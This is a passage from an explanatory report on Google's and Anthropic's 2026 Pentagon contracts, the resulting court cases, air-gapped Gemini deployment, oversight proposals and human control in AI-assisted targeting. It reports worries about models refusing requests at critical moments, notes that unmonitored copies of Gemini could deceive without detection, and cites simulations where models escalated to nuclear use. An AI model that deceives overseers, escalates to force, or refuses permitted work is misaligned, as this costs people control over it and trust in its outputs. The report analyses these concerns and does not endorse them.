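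On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two court cases

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco it challenged Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under Section 3252, a law that lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive computer systems. It asked the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to overturn a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

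The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions were aimed at foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic posed such a risk. Anthropic cannot change Claude or switch it off once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

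Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude days before he called the company a danger, and that officials had since discussed working with it on Mythos, a newer model. But Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so her ruling does not oblige it to buy on Anthropic's terms.

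The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Google signed its agreement 19 days after the ruling.

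Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that AI's unpredictability was itself a reason for concern. On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

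The rulings differ partly because they concern different statutes, but the judges also disagree about whether the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit is the higher court, but its decisions do not bind Lin, whose court is in a different circuit.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former US officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear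 the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

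### Why the Pentagon wants these terms

The Pentagon's main argument, made by both Trump and Hegseth, is that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces fight, not a company's terms of service. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). It says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it. Amodei accepted part of this argument, agreeing in his 26 February statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

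The argument is strongest against restrictions that a supplier can interpret as it goes along, because a commander cannot plan around a decision someone else may make later. It is weaker against a short list of bans that both sides accept in advance, because the Pentagon could plan around those or buy another model for the banned uses.

A model that refuses a request at a critical moment could lead to deaths, and the trouble at the Centers for Disease Control shows that such refusals happen. They come from a model's training and filters, so a contractual ban on mass surveillance cannot make software stop working during a battle. Google's reported duty to adjust its filters addresses this reliability problem directly, and the Pentagon could have had that duty together with binding limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

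The Pentagon also wanted never again to depend on a single AI supplier. Its break with Anthropic had shown the problems this could cause. Hegseth called the company a security risk, yet insisted that it keep providing its services during the six-month phase-out. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were still completing the move.

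With the agreements of 1 May, the Pentagon has eight suppliers for its classified networks. If one later objects to a particular use, the Pentagon can turn to the others. This weakens the bargaining position of each company, including Google, and the argument that a refusal by Google in April would have kept advanced AI out of classified work. A refusal would still have kept Google's own models out, as the employees who signed the open letter had asked.

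## Whether Google can see, veto or stop a military use

Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon, and Kirsch complained that Google had none. The word "veto" covers several powers that a supplier can hold separately. A supplier might be able to see what a customer is doing with its product, forbid a use in advance by contract, block a use technically, or withdraw the service after a use it objects to.

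When an ordinary business uses Gemini over the internet, Google can scan its requests, ban some uses in its terms, block others with filters, and close the account. On the Pentagon's classified networks, Google probably cannot see the requests and has no right to forbid a lawful use. It has reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks, and it could withdraw the service only slowly.

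### How Gemini runs on an isolated network

Google's product for customers of this kind is Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes the installation. Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling, and a hardware company ships servers already fitted into racks. Because the site has no internet connection, someone downloads the software elsewhere, carries it in on a portable drive and checks a digital fingerprint to confirm that the files are intact. After that, the system needs no link to Google. Google Cloud's datasheet, *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, calls it "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity".

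Google's managers reassured staff that the company was only "providing API access to our commercial models". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. Most developers who use Gemini's API send their requests to Google's data centres, where Google can check them. Turner called the reassurance misleading. He supposed that Google installs servers inside the military's computing cluster and that military software sends its requests to those servers. Google would still be providing API access, but both the software and the servers would be inside the classified network.

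Turner called this set-up "my guess", and neither Google nor the Pentagon has published a description of the installation, but the available evidence fits the guess well. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed a week before the April signing, lists three versions of Gemini among the services cleared for Secret work. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said the two sides were discussing extra racks of processors for Distributed Cloud because the secure sites did not yet have much of the necessary hardware. The Pentagon's 1 May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, said the eight companies would provide resources to deploy their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, but did not say who would monitor the models.

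An API does protect Google's property. The *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, the product's standard conditions, allow customers to send requests to Gemini but not to download any part of it.

The same terms complicate Turner's account because they offer Gemini's API only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution", which suggests that people working for Google may run the servers even on an isolated site. If the Pentagon accepted that condition, some Google engineers with security clearances could be working inside the network. They might not be allowed to read requests, and they could not legally tell uncleared colleagues about anything secret they saw. A few employees might therefore know about a use that Google's leaders and ethics reviewers did not. The April agreement may differ from the standard terms.

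### What remains of each power

Google's list of cleared services includes audit logging and monitoring, so the system can keep records of its use. The records stay inside the network, and the Pentagon presumably decides who reads them. Anthropic was in much the same position when it supplied the Pentagon. Its contract was stricter than Google's, but a supplier cannot detect a banned use just because the contract bans it. Turner writes that Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

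Google seems to have wanted the power to forbid some uses. In mid-April, according to Tom's Hardware, it was pushing for contract language prohibiting domestic mass surveillance, as well as fully autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract it signed uses "should not" and expressly states that Google has no veto over lawful decisions. By the day of the signing, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was telling staff in a newsletter that the company strongly supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use", Transformer reported.

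Gemini's training goes with it onto the classified network, so a copy there will at first refuse some of the requests that the public version refuses. Google has reportedly promised to help the Pentagon adjust the filters. Its standard terms already allow for customers who switch filters off, or have Google do it, and make those customers solely responsible for the results. But under the standard terms, Google decides whether a service permits such changes at all.

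Google's remaining option is to withdraw its service. The standard terms let it suspend a generative AI service immediately if it suspects a customer of using the service to build a competing model or of offering it to children, or if the customer fails to keep the model secure. None of these grounds concerns weapons or surveillance. The terms also incorporate Google's general list of prohibited uses, but the main contract sets the penalty for breaking it, and the Pentagon's contract is secret. When a contract ends, the customer must delete the models. Google cannot switch off a disconnected system remotely, so it would have to rely on the Pentagon to comply or on its own staff inside a military site.

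Google could stop delivering new versions of Gemini. The installed copy would keep working, but it would gradually become less useful, because an AI model falls behind its competitors within months.

Anthropic's removal gives some idea of how a withdrawal by Google would affect the Pentagon. In September, more than six months after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Maven had switched months earlier. According to Vincent, Michael also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had led the fight against Anthropic, so he had reason to call the change a success. Even so, the Pentagon did replace its only supplier. If Google left, the Pentagon would need to do a lot of technical work but would probably lose little capability.

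### Who watches the model itself

Turner's worry about deceptive models comes from the same isolation. Before releasing a powerful model, a careful developer writes a "safety case", an argument that the model will not cause a catastrophe. Turner thinks any credible safety case from Google DeepMind would rely heavily on people or software reading the model's chain of thought for signs of deception. Google discusses this kind of monitoring in its policy on severe AI risks. If nobody does this monitoring on the classified network, the safety case no longer covers the copy of Gemini that runs there.

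Under Google's standard terms, a customer may retrain Gemini on its own data where the service allows it, and Google then has no access to the retrained version. The Pentagon could therefore have a model whose behaviour Google has never tested.

Turner hopes the armed forces will train their own monitors, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI models. He does not want Google's engineers to read military secrets. He claims that the armed forces will not train monitors by default, but this is hard to check. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote in a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details of its testing or safeguards. The Pentagon might have capable monitors that it has not disclosed. There is no public evidence that Gemini has deceived anyone on these networks, but without monitoring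 there might be none even if it had.

### The drone-swarm contest

On 11 February 2026, Google told the government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million military contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, a few weeks after submitting its entry.

Google left the contest almost eleven weeks before signing the April agreement. It left before the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of how Google would behave under the same pressure. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* puts both events "on the same day", but only the news of them coincided.

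Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg, which broke the story, saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Turner, who was otherwise scathing about Google's safeguards, accepted this as proof that the company has a review that can sometimes stop a project. But Google gave the government a different reason, and so avoided stating a principle that staff or customers could later hold it to.

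The review could work because the Pentagon had described the product it wanted and its purpose, and Google had until a set date to pull out. A general licence provides none of these. If a Pentagon team now uses Gemini to write control software for a drone swarm, it does not have to send Google a proposal, so the ethics reviewers have nothing to review. The Next Web interprets the two decisions as a distinction between building weapons and selling general-purpose tools. Google can maintain that distinction only for what it builds itself, because customers decide whether to build weapons with the tools it supplies.

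Hassabis has said that the benefits of any project must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner also pointed out that Google cannot weigh the benefits and harms of a use it never hears about.

### Turner's framework

The 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules that Turner took to his lunch with Dean were meant to give Google some of these powers. He has since published a generic version, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, in which "The Company" stands for Google.

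It contains two standards, one on force and one on profiling. The standard on force says that the company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable, accountable person makes an independent judgement about each attack. Defences against incoming missiles are exempt. The standard on profiling forbids using bulk data, including data bought from brokers, to profile a person or give them a risk score unless investigators already have specific grounds for looking at that person. For US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and for anyone on US soil, a judge would also have to approve the analysis.

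A review body of seven would check contracts against the standards. Four members would be AI researchers, two would come from the teams that sell to governments, and one would be a specialist in another field, such as the law of war. They would have ten working days, extendable by ten more. They could not block a contract. If they found that one broke a standard, only the chief scientist or the chief executive could decide to go ahead, and would have to explain the decision in writing. A yearly report to the company's AI staff would give the number of these decisions. A neutral auditor, acceptable to both the company and the customer, would verify compliance.

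The standards could go into a contract even for classified work, as Anthropic's two bans did. The right to read the government's legal memoranda would be harder to obtain, because governments guard such advice closely and the Pentagon would be reluctant to show it to a supplier.

The review body would be most useful before the contract is signed, while the two sides are still discussing what the customer wants. For classified projects, two or three members with Top Secret clearance would read the details and give the others an unclassified summary. Turner argues that these summaries belong to the company and that the government cannot classify them. This is doubtful, because US secrecy rules also cover classified information restated in new words. For example, a finding that a particular system gives officers too little time to think could reveal how the system works. Turner anticipated such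 disputes, and his draft would release a member from the duty to report if an independent lawyer confirmed a real legal risk, which many lawyers would do.

An auditor is a more promising option. A person with the right clearance could read the logs inside the network and tell Google only whether the Pentagon was keeping to the contract. No secret data would have to leave the network, but the Pentagon would have to agree to the arrangement.

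The yearly report would be easier still, because it would contain only numbers, including how many reviews secrecy had cut short. Staff might learn that the chief executive had overruled three findings, but not whether they concerned a missile or a database. Under the draft, employees assigned to a government project could also ask whether leaders had overruled a finding against it and, if so, refuse to continue without losing their jobs. Researchers who make general improvements to Gemini, the group most like those who resigned, would not have this right.

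The framework's rules on where models may run would have had the largest effect. For targeting or for profiling individuals, the company would have to host the model itself or keep a permanent connection to the customer's site, and in either case monitor use and be able to suspend the service within 72 hours. Google already sells a connected version of Distributed Cloud, which Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes as running on hardware that Google manages. Customers on an isolated network would get only narrow models for tasks such as translation or maintenance, and the abilities needed for targeting and profiling would be removed as far as possible. These licences would expire after a year.

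Turner disagreed with the open letter's demand that Google refuse all classified work, but his draft rules would have excluded most of what the April agreement covers. They do not allow a company to put a general-purpose model such as Gemini on an isolated network for any purpose. The draft was looser than Google's practice on autonomous systems. It exempts research on them as long as nobody uses them against real targets, so it might have let Google stay in the drone-swarm contest.

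Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He thinks Google could then have walked away. His design also relied heavily on the chief scientist, who would appoint the reviewers. Turner wrote the role for Dean, who left less than four months after the signing. In that case, the draft passes the chief scientist's powers to the review body's chair, but that would help only if the body already existed.

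### Whether a supplier should have such powers

Many people would say Google should not have a veto. American voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to pay for a war, but the public has no say in who runs Google. Its executives have not seen the intelligence that commanders act on, and they have commercial interests. Many of the employees who objected live in London and cannot vote in US elections. A company that could refuse to help with an air strike could also refuse to help defend an ally, perhaps to protect its sales in another country. The Pentagon made much the same argument against Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* recounts.

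This argument is most persuasive against a power to block or withdraw a service during an operation. It is less persuasive against a refusal to sell, because the government still makes the military decision and can buy from someone else. That reply weakens as more suppliers refuse together. Turner hoped that Google might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier. If the three companies had insisted on the same limits, their unelected executives would have held something much closer to a veto over the Pentagon.

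Critics of the Pentagon also question whether its current arrangements amount to democratic control. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight companies' agreements. She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to select targets or to analyse commercially bought data. She wrote that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts beyond the standard of lawful operational use. Warren belongs to the opposition party, and the Pentagon does not have to answer a letter from one senator. But elected legislators cannot supervise terms they have not seen. When the Pentagon says that elected leaders should decide, in practice this means that the president and his appointees decide.

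Suppliers may also be liable for what their customers do. Turner's framework cites *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, in which a federal appeals court in 2026 upheld a $42 million verdict against a military contractor over the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The contractor had argued that it was working under government direction. No court has yet held an AI company liable on similar grounds, and supplying software is very different from taking part in interrogations. Still, a company that a court could hold liable has a legitimate interest in knowing what its customer does.

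Several groups that want tighter limits don't want companies to set them either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the law should set the limits, rather than unilateral decisions by the Pentagon or Silicon Valley, and supports Elissa Slotkin's proposal in Congress. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) calls the companies' red lines a remarkably low bar, because they concentrate on fully autonomous weapons and distract from the decision-support systems the same companies are already helping to build. Turner's framework would let the company retire each standard once Congress had passed a law at least as strict. Congress has not passed such a law, and a defender of the Pentagon could answer that this inaction is also a choice by elected representatives.

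Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness and human oversight before the Pentagon awards a contract. The group argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Officials would check whether systems meet the standards, so no company would gain a say over operations.

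The democratic objection hardly applies to the power to know. An auditor who read the logs and reported to Congress would give Google no control over any operation, and would tell elected representatives more than they know now. The open letter complained that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The Pentagon has good reasons to deny a supplier the power to stop them, but much weaker reasons to keep an independent, security-cleared auditor from seeing the records.

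## Human oversight when AI helps to choose targets

An auditor could confirm from the Pentagon's logs that an officer had approved every strike, but would find it harder to tell whether the officer had enough time and information to notice a mistake. Much of what the people who resigned said about the battlefield concerns this difference between approving a strike and being able to check it.

The present and former employees who spoke to the BBC doubted that people would keep enough control at critical moments, and thought current models were too unsafe for military use. In his February message to colleagues, Turner asked how they could uphold the AI Principles against pressure for "offensive military use without humans in the loop". He later wrote that the US armed forces want to use AI in lethal autonomous weapons. He also predicted that officials would never tell Google if they had used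 Gemini in a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Liguori feared that the technology would make war easier to escalate.

In these statements, nobody alleges that Gemini has already picked a target. Their concerns also require different remedies. More reliable models would partly satisfy the BBC's interviewees, but could make Liguori's fear more realistic, because armed forces would use them more often. Turner wanted a person to judge each attack independently.

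### Approving, supervising and choosing from a list

Specialists describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force on its own, but an operator can override it, according to a definition cited in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article arguing for meaningful human control. If the operator is distracted or the enemy jams the radio link, an on-the-loop weapon may still attack, while an in-the-loop weapon will not.

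The same drone can be used with or without a person deciding whether to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, made by the US company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", and it can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decided whether to attack. An army could remove that step just by changing its procedures.

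Some weapons already operate with nobody in either position. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, can find, select and attack targets without a radio link. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for and attacks enemy radar, and arguably also meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Human approval can also cover more than one target. The Pentagon calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. An officer approved an attack on the formation, but it is unclear whether that approval lets the swarm search the area for each tank.

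A decision-support system proposes targets to an officer but does not fire weapons itself. The officer formally has as much control as with any in-the-loop weapon, but relies on the software for much of what they know about the target and may never see the possibilities it ranked low. Opinio Juris argues that such systems leave less time for decisions and make oversight harder, and that armed forces deploy them without transparent testing.

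Air defence provides a case of operators trusting a machine too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew could have held fire, but they had very little time and believed the display.

### From sensor data to a strike

US doctrine divides an attack on a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Planned strikes go through a longer process with more paperwork. The table simplifies both processes and marks where a language model such as Gemini could be used.

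| Stage | What happens | Where a language model could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drones, satellites and intercepts produce video, images and messages | Translating and summarising messages |
| Detection | Software or analysts mark vehicles, launchers and buildings | Describing images, although specialised image-recognition software is the usual tool |
| Identification | Analysts decide what an object is and who uses it | Combining reports and answering analysts' questions |
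| Nomination | Staff propose targets and rank them | Drafting target files and suggesting an order |
| Review | Lawyers and planners check protected sites and estimate civilian harm | Finding the relevant rules and drafting the assessment |
| Approval | A commander accepts or rejects the strike and the proposed weapon | Comparing weapons and writing the recommendation |
| Strike and assessment | A crew or weapon attacks, and analysts study the damage | Turning spoken orders into instructions for drones, or summarising the results |

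Suppose analysts are assessing a warehouse where, according to a four-year-old report, an enemy stores missiles. A clinic has since moved in. A model asked to summarize 60 documents might drop the report's date and write that the building "stores missiles". Planners then rank the building highly because missiles are important targets. The lawyer, asked whether a missile store is a lawful target, correctly answers yes. The commander sees no problem in the file and approves the target.

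Three people can check a target and all rely on the same faulty sentence written by a model. Human analysts can make such mistakes too, and staff officers did so long before language models existed. But a model can make them across hundreds of files in an afternoon, and its prose doesn't show which files are weak. Software could help by linking each statement to a dated source and flagging old sources, though reviewers would still need time to open the links.

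Newer systems could carry out several of these stages in a row. Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, describes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out multi-step actions while commanders consider the options the systems produce. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems would fall under the Pentagon's current definitions. An officer who approved the final plan would be in the loop, although software might already have made dozens of smaller choices.

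### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines many of these stages on one screen. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes it as a platform for battlefield awareness and target recognition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 12 March 2026 that it was in use across the department. Maven has since become a "program of record", which gives it long-term funding.

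Part of Maven's appeal is that it could reduce routine computer work. Christian Brose, a former Senate staff director who is now an executive at Anduril, wrote in 2020 of watching service members manage a dozen chat windows and retype information from one machine into another. Such work is slow and prone to error, and a commander could want Maven for that reason alone, without wanting software to choose whom to kill.

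The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's deadline ran out. On 4 March The Washington Post cited anonymous sources in reporting that Maven, working with Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A week later Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, confirmed that they were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data. He said people would always make the final decision about what to strike.

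Both accounts fit a decision-support system with a person approving each strike. They leave out figures that would show how closely officers checked the software's suggestions before approving them, such as how long they spent on each target and how many suggestions they rejected. The reporting names Claude rather than Gemini, which is unsurprising because Google did not sign the April agreement until two months into the conflict. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also mentions AI-powered systems in the Pentagon's operation in Venezuela.

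A missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to that report, officers had used outdated information about the site, which lay beside an Iranian base and had once been part of it.

Public evidence does not establish that AI had any part in the strike on the school, so it would be wrong to cite it as a proven AI failure. Old data can also mislead an officer using a paper map, and a well-designed system might have detected that the building had changed.

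### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is an internal policy called Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. It does not require a person to approve each attack.

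The directive also has firmer requirements. According to a Department of War summary, a weapon must have been shown to perform reliably under realistic conditions. If the Pentagon built Gemini into a weapon, it would have to test the whole system in this way. People who authorise or operate the weapon must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

But the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Software that only drafts and ranks target files seems to fall under that exclusion. If so, the Pentagon's best-known safeguard on military AI does not apply to the use that the Iran reports describe. Other rules still apply, including the law of war and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the kill chain as a weapon system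 in its own right. By "kill chain" it means the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike.

The word "appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while planners may have weeks to study a bridge, so a single fixed rule would suit one of them badly.

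The flexibility also makes a breach hard to identify. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the reissued directive for keeping the 2012 phrase without clarifying it. Just Security points out that "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners prefer, is no more precise. Americans for Responsible Innovation instead proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence and a power for commanders to waive the rule. Five seconds is enough time to stop an attack that looks obviously wrong on a screen, but not to check the history of a warehouse.

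On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what it changed, so the 2023 text, which was in force when Google signed in April, remains the safest guide. Because the April agreement also relies on the word "appropriate", a looser directive could in effect loosen the contract.

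Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. It also directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were setting up a new command for autonomous warfare, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

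Congress may add its own rules. Several members introduced bills on military AI and civilian protection in 2026, and a separate article in Just Security predicts that the annual defence bill will contain substantive measures on the subject. Another legislative text, AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require the defence secretary to give notice when the Pentagon exempts a weapon from its own rule. This would help outsiders learn of such exemptions, but would not apply to software that the directive does not cover.

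### Experiments on automation bias

Cooper's assurance that people make the final decision matters most if those people can recognise bad advice. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. People can also show "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is good.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some then received a suggestion, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested.

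People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers trust AI more without improving their judgement. The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, so the effect may differ in size among trained analysts.

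In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed volunteers a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteer had to decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave advice, and the volunteer could reconsider. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned the volunteers that it could be wrong.

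When the robot disagreed with them, volunteers changed their minds in most cases, and about two-thirds of the time in the larger of the two experiments. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time, no better than chance. However, the task was deliberately hard and gave them no source to check. An officer with a map, a second camera and ten minutes to check them would have more reason to resist a machine's advice.

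Professional training does not remove the problem, at least in medicine. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged about 73%, against 85% for the others. Of the three experiments, this is the closest to an officer reading an AI-written target file, because professionals were judging fluent text in their own field. However, the trial was small, and its results may not apply to targeting officers.

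In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. No model gave way, although some reduced the level of violence. The models recognised the crises as simulations, and nobody proposes to let Gemini lead a nuclear power. The result is more relevant to a staff officer who asks a model to list the options in a crisis, since the model's suggestions may favour force.

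### A hypothetical day of targeting

All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the volume of targets affects human review. They are not estimates for Iran or any other war.

Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers, who each spend eight hours a day checking targets that software has proposed. That gives 4,800 minutes of checking, or 16 minutes per target if the software proposes 300 a day. If 5% of the proposals (15) are wrong and the reviewers catch 80% of those, they approve three wrong targets a day.

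The calculation is simple:

wrong approvals = proposals × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss

If the software now proposes 1,200 targets a day and the headquarters hires no more reviewers, they have four minutes for each target. The table shows what happens if reviewers maintain their success rate, if haste cuts it to 50%, and if it falls to 50% but the headquarters also obtains software that makes half as many errors.

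| Case | Proposals a day | Minutes per target | Wrong proposals | Errors caught | Wrong approvals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 16 | 15 | 80% | 3 |
| More targets, same quality of review | 1,200 | 4 | 60 | 80% | 12 |
| More targets, hurried review | 1,200 | 4 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Better software, hurried review | 1,200 | 4 | 30 | 50% | 15 |

With hurried review, the number of targets rises fourfold and wrong approvals rise tenfold. To keep wrong approvals to three a day with the original software, reviewers would have to catch 95% of the errors in a quarter of the time. The headquarters could instead hire 30 more reviewers, which would restore the 16 minutes of review per target but still leave 12 wrong approvals a day.

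In the last row, wrong targets make up about 1.3% of all approvals, compared with 1% at the start, so each strike is almost as likely to be right as before. Wrong strikes increase fivefold mainly because there are about four times as many strikes. An officer might reasonably call this a small loss of accuracy, but Liguori's objection to making war easier concerns the total.

A second reviewer would help only by catching mistakes that the first one missed. If each reviewer independently caught 80% of the errors, the three wrong approvals described at the start would fall to fewer than one on average. But two people who read the same AI-written summary will probably miss the same things. Giving the second reviewer the original images and reports, without the software's conclusion, would be better.

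### The military's case for AI in targeting

The case for limiting human deliberation is clearest in defence. Missiles and drones can arrive faster than a crew can discuss them, and an attacker can send more than people can track. Delay can kill the people the defences are meant to protect. Even strict proposals, such as Turner's, make exceptions for these defences. The Patriot accidents are a reason to improve identification and training, but few people would conclude that a crew should discuss every incoming missile.

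Supporters argue that faster and better information can also protect civilians during attacks. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers it plausible that AI will improve accuracy and reduce mistaken identification. It describes systems designed to pause an attack when they recognise the symbols on humanitarian buildings or detect civilians wandering into the area.

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed a car for hours and believed that its driver, an aid worker, was preparing an attack. An Air Force review later found that video had shown a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. People made this mistake while watching live video, and software that searched the video for children and raised an alarm might have prevented it. A fair assessment of AI would therefore compare it with real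 analysts, who make mistakes.

There is good evidence that Maven saves labour. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Emelia Probasco (2024) studied its use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. With about 20 people, the corps could match the targeting output of a headquarters that had needed about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Those 20 people would also have to notice the software's mistakes.

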